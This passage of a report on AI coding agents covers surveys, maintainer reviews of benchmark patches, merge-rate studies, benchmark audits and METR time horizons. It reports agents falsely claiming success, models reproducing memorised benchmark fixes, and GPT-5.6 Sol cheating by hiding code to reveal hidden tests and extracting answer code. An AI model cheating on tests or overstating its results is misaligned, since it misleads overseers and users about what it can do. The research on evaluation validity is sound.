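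The developers also kept requests small. Some wrote plans with 70 or more steps, but on average they had the agent carry out only about two at a time. The founder's experience with the long list of fixes suggests why. The survey answers on which jobs suit agents follow a similar pattern, as Huang and colleagues counted them:

| Type of work | Respondents who found agents suitable | Respondents who found them unsuitable |
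|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Standard or starter code | 25 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Long sessions, or consistency between tasks | 4 | 8 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

These counts come from open-ended answers, so a respondent who didn't mention a type of work may have had no opinion on it. False reports also came up, and one respondent always told the agent to "stop claiming victory so soon".

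The founder, the Alberta researcher and Russo supervise agents much as most experienced developers in the survey do, while Luu's preference for testing over review is unusual. But the survey has its own bias. Huang and colleagues deliberately sought people interested in agents, so developers who had tried agents and given up are probably missing. They invited 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied.

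The fieldwork also ended before the change of opinion in December. Some engineers have since relaxed how they review code. The calv.info blogger no longer reads every line of every pull request and relies on other agents to find subtle bugs. In August 2026, Willison argued that users must be able to verify an agent's changes with confidence, but that reading every line had never been the most effective way to do it.

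## Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Tests can miss serious faults, such as the security hole in the website founder's author dashboard. In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches, even after allowing for how strict the reviewers were.

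### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR took the AI patches from Epoch AI's earlier runs of the benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, along with 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged.

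METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood before the fix, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged.

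Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which made the review more lenient than usual in that respect. Because the projects' automated checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

METR counted a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests. Some of those tests are known to be flawed, and this rule would understate the agents' performance if the tests often failed good patches. To check for this, METR had maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue.

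### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. On average they rated those patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned finishing touches on which maintainers differ. To avoid holding the models to a standard that merged human work didn't meet, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

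adjusted score = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scores 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

After the correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and got a similar result.

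The correction is rougher than the margin of error suggests, because METR treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could easily be between 55% and 81%, which would give a model at 34% before correction a corrected score between 42% and 62%. The human patches were also finished work that had already been through each project's review, whereas the AI patches were first attempts.

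The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so part of the difference between projects may reflect the standards of individual reviewers.

### How the faults changed from model to model

The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

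Poor code quality can be hard to detect from a program's output. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project whose maintainer wanted a single function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the patch.

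The table lists METR's five models by how many of their patches passed the tests. It also gives each model's time horizon, which is METR's estimate of the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, out of 95 issues | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
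| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but many more also passed the tests without, in the maintainers' view, properly fixing the issue. Acceptance hardly rose with Opus 4, but on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced a patch whose only fault was its code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models but wrote substantially worse code by the maintainers' standards.

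In this small sample, Anthropic's models first became better at writing code that works and later at writing code that maintainers would accept. Test scores alone are a misleading measure of this progress. Nine more patches passed the tests from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, although maintainers accepted few additional ones, and only three more passed from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, when the code itself improved.

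The time horizons are rough because nearly all the tasks are short, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR trusts the large difference between the two columns but not the trend within either. The slowdown in its 2025 trial was surprising partly because the best models at the time passed the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR says the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

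### Why the slower trend is weak evidence

METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Agents may have been improving faster at passing tests than at writing code people want, but the true difference could be zero.

The result also depends on which models and projects METR includes. When it included only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a margin of error of about 24 points. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores instead rose faster than the test scores. The trend line is based on five models, four of them from one company, so it can easily change in this way.

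Even a reliable difference between the gains in pass rate and acceptance rate would be easy to misread. If maintainers always accept half the patches that pass the tests, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% in a year, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. The acceptance rate gains 10 points fewer than the pass rate, although a patch that passes the tests is as likely to be accepted as before.

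Because a flat line predicted the five merge rates better than METR's rising one, one reader of the study went further and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five results are too few to support that either. A merge rate also doesn't change when a model goes from failing the tests to producing a working patch that only needs tidying, which was much of the progress between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.

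### A field study of 567 Claude Code pull requests

Agents appear far more successful in studies of real projects. For *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests from late February to the end of April 2025 that contained the line "Generated with Claude Code". Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model at the time. They matched 567 of these pull requests, from 157 projects, with the same number of human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects.

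The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Watanabe and colleagues also counted how many were merged as a single commit, with no changes after submission. The table gives each group as a share of all 567 pull requests.

| Outcome | With Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without changes | 261 (46%) | 302 (53%) |
| Merged after changes | 214 (38%) | 214 (38%) |
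| Closed without merging | 92 (16%) | 51 (9%) |

Matching by author and project removes many, but not all, differences between the groups. The Claude Code pull requests typically added twice as many lines, and more of them concerned tests, documentation or refactoring. The search also relied on a label that developers can delete, so some "human" pull requests may have involved an agent too.

Nearly half of the Claude Code pull requests that needed changes had bugs to fix. In one, the agent's code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, so a developer made the program stop before it could continue with damaged data. Some needed updated documentation (29%), restructured code (27%) or a different style (23%). Claude co-wrote some of the later commits in 41% of these pull requests, so developers often used the agent to fix its own work.

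### Selection and revision before submission

METR's figures include everything the agents produced, even patches that failed the tests, whereas Watanabe and colleagues could see only the work that developers decided to submit on GitHub. Those developers had also chosen which jobs to give Claude Code, and they could throw away a bad attempt, start again or edit the code before anyone else saw it.

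Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and only 50 are good enough to merge. If the developer recognises and discards 40 of the bad ones, 60 patches reach the project. The project merges the 50 good ones and rejects the other 10, for a merge rate of 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that succeeds half the time could have a merge rate like the one in the field study.

Records of real sessions also show that developers discard much of the code that agents write. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest, and the agents themselves rewrote a smaller part. In about half of all turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted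 it. These users were early adopters of a logging tool, so they may be unusually demanding or unusually willing to experiment.

Maintainers merged only 46% of the Claude Code pull requests exactly as first submitted, which is much closer to METR's result than 83.8% is. The figure for human pull requests was 53%, so people's first submissions often needed more work too. The comparison with METR is loose, because a first submission may already include a developer's own edits, and later commits may just finish planned work.

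Lenient review may also explain some of the difference. Half the merged Claude Code pull requests were accepted within about 75 minutes, which suggests that many of the authors were regular project members. Colleagues check a regular member's work less closely than a stranger's.

A larger and more recent study also found that agents' work fares slightly worse than people's under similar conditions. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests containing code that sets up servers, networks and permissions. Some came from developers who didn't disclose using an agent but whose commits carried traces of one. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests, compared with 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate for these pull requests was 4 percentage points lower than for human ones,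 so the higher overall rate reflects which projects used agents more than it reflects the agents' code.

Pull requests that openly carried an agent's name had a merge rate 8.4 percentage points lower than human ones for the same type of change in the same repository. Developers may check such work less carefully before submitting it, or reviewers may distrust the label, but merge rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

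When submitters do little or no checking, maintainers have to do it instead. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786, few of which were merged. The number opened per month rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level until the data ended in July. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The count misses cases that maintainers didn't label, and part of the rise may be due to more maintainers using the label.

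### Merge rates by agent

Several 2026 studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues examined 33,596 of these pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) and report that projects merged 71.5% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation but 55% for changes meant to make software faster. Merged changes tended to be smaller and to fail fewer automated checks. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only the 8,106 bug fixes.

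| Agent | All pull requests merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 42.4% |

Claude Code's merge rate is much lower here than in the field study, partly because open pull requests count as unmerged here. Of its 115 bug fixes, 24 were still open. Projects had merged 66 of the 91 they had decided on, or 73%.

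The rates are also a poor way to rank the agents, because their work reaches reviewers at different stages. Some of the rejected pull requests contained no code because the agent had crashed or hit a usage limit. A Claude Code user would normally abandon such an attempt in the terminal, so it would never count as a rejection. Projects also handled each agent's work differently. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found that reviewers had given feedback on or edited 29 of Copilot's 49, but only one of Codex's 167.

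### Why projects reject agents' fixes

Researchers have used comments, test results and project history to try to work out why maintainers rejected fixes. Alam and colleagues read 326 rejected fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh read 306 from the same collection, but left out fixes by Codex, for *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

| Reason for rejection | Alam and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
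|---|---|---|
| Another pull request solved or replaced it | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Failed tests or automated checks | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Closed after a period of inactivity | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| No clear reason | 4.0% | 49.3% |

Leaving out Codex explains most of the difference in failed tests, because Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 cases that Alam and colleagues found. It doesn't explain why one group found no clear reason for half the rejections, while the other had only 4% in that category. The two groups probably differed in how much they inferred from limited records, so neither set of percentages deserves much weight.

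Both groups nevertheless found many rejections that had little to do with the code. Maintainers had sometimes merged another fix first, lost interest or never replied. Peralta and colleagues attributed 36% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31% to the project's workflow, and found no visible reason for the other 33%. Agents' mistakes could therefore account for about a third to two-thirds of rejections. In the Claude Code field study, 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests were also closed without explanation.

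METR's maintainers, by contrast, had to judge the code and choose a reason each time they rejected a patch. METR's study is therefore better evidence about the quality of unaided patches, while the GitHub studies are better evidence about what happens to agents' work after people have filtered it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code that follows.

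### One attempt, with older models

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. An agent that ignored a naming rule might have fixed the problem in a minute if someone had pointed it out. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the code quality faults. A future study could give agents and people the same chance to revise and measure how long each takes to finish a patch.

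The patches also came from a single harness, which Epoch AI has since updated and whose scores tended to be lower than those model developers reported. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, so the study does not cover the improvement that many engineers noticed that December.

FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the LOG_WARNING task, offers some evidence about newer models. Cognition, which makes Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who wrote the tasks and decided what a patch must do to be mergeable. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tested, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

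Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5, which the company released the same month, scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, up from about 10% for the previous Opus model. Both companies sell coding tools, and the tasks are too different from METR's for a direct comparison. Still, the benchmark penalises poor code as well as broken code, so the threefold rise suggests that agents were getting better at more than passing tests.

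## Benchmark scores as evidence of progress

For a year and a half, AI companies advertised new coding models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores for it on 23 February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, after a second audit. The two audits give enough detail to estimate how much of the rise in scores could have come from faults in the benchmarks.

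### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported.

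They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears in the human fix but not in the task description. A working solution that gives the function a different name therefore fails before the tests check what it does.

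In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs in the same function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no others would then score 83.6%, which is within three points of the best score at the time.

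Earlier checks had been more reassuring. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks were flawed. They had examined 40 tasks that none of the five leading entries could solve and judged 14 of them invalid.

### Answers in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, even though their unfair tests should have lowered its score. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, so the model had evidently learned about the change from its training data.

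A model that has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training can score well without being better at programming, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from popular public repositories, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier.

OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to try different prompts. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code for a Django login fix from part of the issue's title. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix from only a task's ID.

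GPT-5 had the answers when it asked the questions, so it could have leaked them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall, so readers can't calculate how many points contamination added. But the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, but a gain this small is weak evidence of better programming.

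### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built SWE-Bench Pro to have longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

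An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then used agents based on Codex to inspect each one in its repository, run the tests and study models' failed attempts. A researcher made the final decision, and this process identified 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

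If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. At least 75 of those must be broken, even if the model solved every sound task. The table repeats the calculation with each of the audit's two counts.

| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, with a researcher's decision | 200 | 531 | 56 |
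| OpenAI's rounded figure of 30% | 219 | 512 | 75 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 |

The real number is probably higher, because a model is unlikely to solve every sound task. If it solved 90% of the 512 sound tasks, about 126 of its passes would be on broken tasks.

A model can pass a broken task because many faults make a task unfair but not impossible, and one kind makes it too easy. In tasks with that fault, the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers classified this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents did so in about 30 (4.1%).

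These easy tasks don't account for all the passes. By the engineers' count, at least 36 of the 105 passes must have been on tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. By the agents' lower counts, at least 26 of 56 must have been on such tasks.

On some of those tasks, a model may have followed the repository's conventions and happened to choose the name the tests expected. It may also have memorized the fix during training. In February, OpenAI found signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though they were rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix exactly.

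According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying fixes from the projects' commit histories. Copying can raise scores on sound tasks too, so the number of broken tasks doesn't capture the whole problem.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Jatin Ganhotra, who studies coding benchmarks, proposes that every published leaderboard come with a record of how it was checked. The record would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, a second score on the sound tasks would have replaced the minimums in the table with an actual count.

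### METR's time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are, so 80% on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 40% on another. METR instead estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents make six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the human time, which can be written as

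p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, where the same curve gives 80% success. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded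 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date METR added or reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

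Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

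That is faster than at least one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The November figure is close to 40 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the January forecasts for software much too conservative.

### Uncertainty in the horizons

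The exact values have become less reliable as agents have improved. At the start of 2026, METR's task suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) noted that none took more than 30 hours. When an agent solves many of the longest tasks, few failures remain from which to estimate its limit.

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

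The November suite has much longer tasks, but the time a human would need for most of them is an estimate, and such estimates can be far off. Brand and Denain describe a small check in which METR timed engineers on four SWE-bench Verified fixes that reviewers had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

METR also cautions that its contractors, like the agents, start without knowing the project. Their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who has maintained the code for years. The developers in METR's 2025 trial knew their code well, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what such a developer does in a day.

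Cheating also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but found that the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. It detected more attempts than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) adds that its own prompts may affect how often models cheat.

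One reanalysis suggests that METR's individual time horizons are less certain than their trend. METR's standard method treats the human time for each task as exact, even if it comes from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and for people who failed. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon does not change the doubling time.

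The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth may have come from models crossing this range, which current models are well past.

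### Tasks without an automatic check

Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In earlier work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result. This is consistent with maintainers rejecting patches that had passed the tests. The November update adds tasks that depend more on judgement.

In one task, models design a new AI evaluation for METR's staff to score. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

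Models have made some progress even at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them. METR (2026) reports that its tests of Opus 5.5 before release used just five tasks in all.

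Training may explain some of the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model when its code passes a test, but a good choice of research direction is harder to reward because its results may take months to appear. Automatically graded benchmarks may therefore favour the skills that are easiest to train.

### The coding benchmarks of autumn 2026

Companies and independent testers now use several coding benchmarks. Cognition released a new version of FrontierCode in October and compares it with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. Anthropic had used an earlier version of FrontierCode to present Claude Fable 5. Meta introduced ProgramBench in May. METR and the research group Epoch AI run their own tests.

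The benchmarks differ in how much instruction the agent gets. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, the agent has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists which features to include and leave out, describes the hidden tests and sets a minimum speedup of 5,000 times. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives less complete instructions, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the program, a good solution fixes both.

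The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's new tasks spent over 40 hours on each. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, because reviewers found problems in that change or wanted to improve it. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The table shows the best result for six of the eight models that Cognition compared.

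| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The new, harder version separates the models more clearly. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. It led SWE-2 by less than 5 points on the old version and almost 22 on the new one. Models with similar scores on an easier benchmark can therefore differ widely on bigger jobs.

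ProgramBench tests agents on longer tasks. An agent receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent has up to six hours and no internet access, and it solves a task only if every test passes. Another agent wrote the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 new tasks with more checks for duplicated tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat.

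Private code offers better protection from contamination. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in September, that uses code licensed from real businesses. Its tasks include correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code got the highest score, 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so an agent that goes from always failing one task to always solving it gains 10 percentage points.

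### What a rising score still shows

A large rise can be good evidence of progress even on a flawed benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% took the number of passes from about 170 to 587, a gain of 417. Even if agents had at first failed all 219 broken tasks and later passed every one, at least 198 of the additional passes would have been on sound tasks, a gain of 27 percentage points. Leaked answers may account for some of those passes, but probably not most, since OpenAI had found little contamination. The last six-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is small enough that flaws in the benchmark could account for all of it.

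Companies' records of their own work also show rapid improvement, though from a much lower level than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its employees' research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

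An agent that can complete half of the tasks that take a person a working week should complete far more than half of those that take two to four hours. OpenAI's tasks are probably harder than other tasks of the same length because they are less clearly described and require knowledge of the company's systems. The completion rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

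The author and investor Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the companies' internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison relies on converting scores from another index into time horizons. Employees may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would make progress look slower.

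In November, Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff needed done. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

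## The fall in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code became less reliable for many users, although the models it ran had not got worse. On 23 April, after about seven weeks of complaints, Anthropic confirmed the decline and traced it to three changes in the harness. Users couldn't see those changes, and Anthropic's own tests had missed or underestimated the damage.

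### From the first complaints to Anthropic's account

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it acts. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. The company started investigating early that month, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

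The complaints became harder to dismiss on 2 April, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, wrote in a GitHub issue that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She supported her claim with an analysis of 6,852 session files. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied within days and disputed her explanation. VentureBeat reports that screenshots of the issue spread widely on X from 11 April. The same day, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied that the company degraded its models to cope with demand.

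Other experienced users had similar trouble. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found that Claude Code ignored instructions and repeated mistakes even with effort set to maximum. Anthropic published its account of the causes on 23 April and reset every subscriber's usage limits.

### Laurenzo's analysis

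*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is based on session files from Ben Vanik, who used Claude Code for systems programming on four projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the files and wrote the text. The main measure was the agent's number of file reads per edit.

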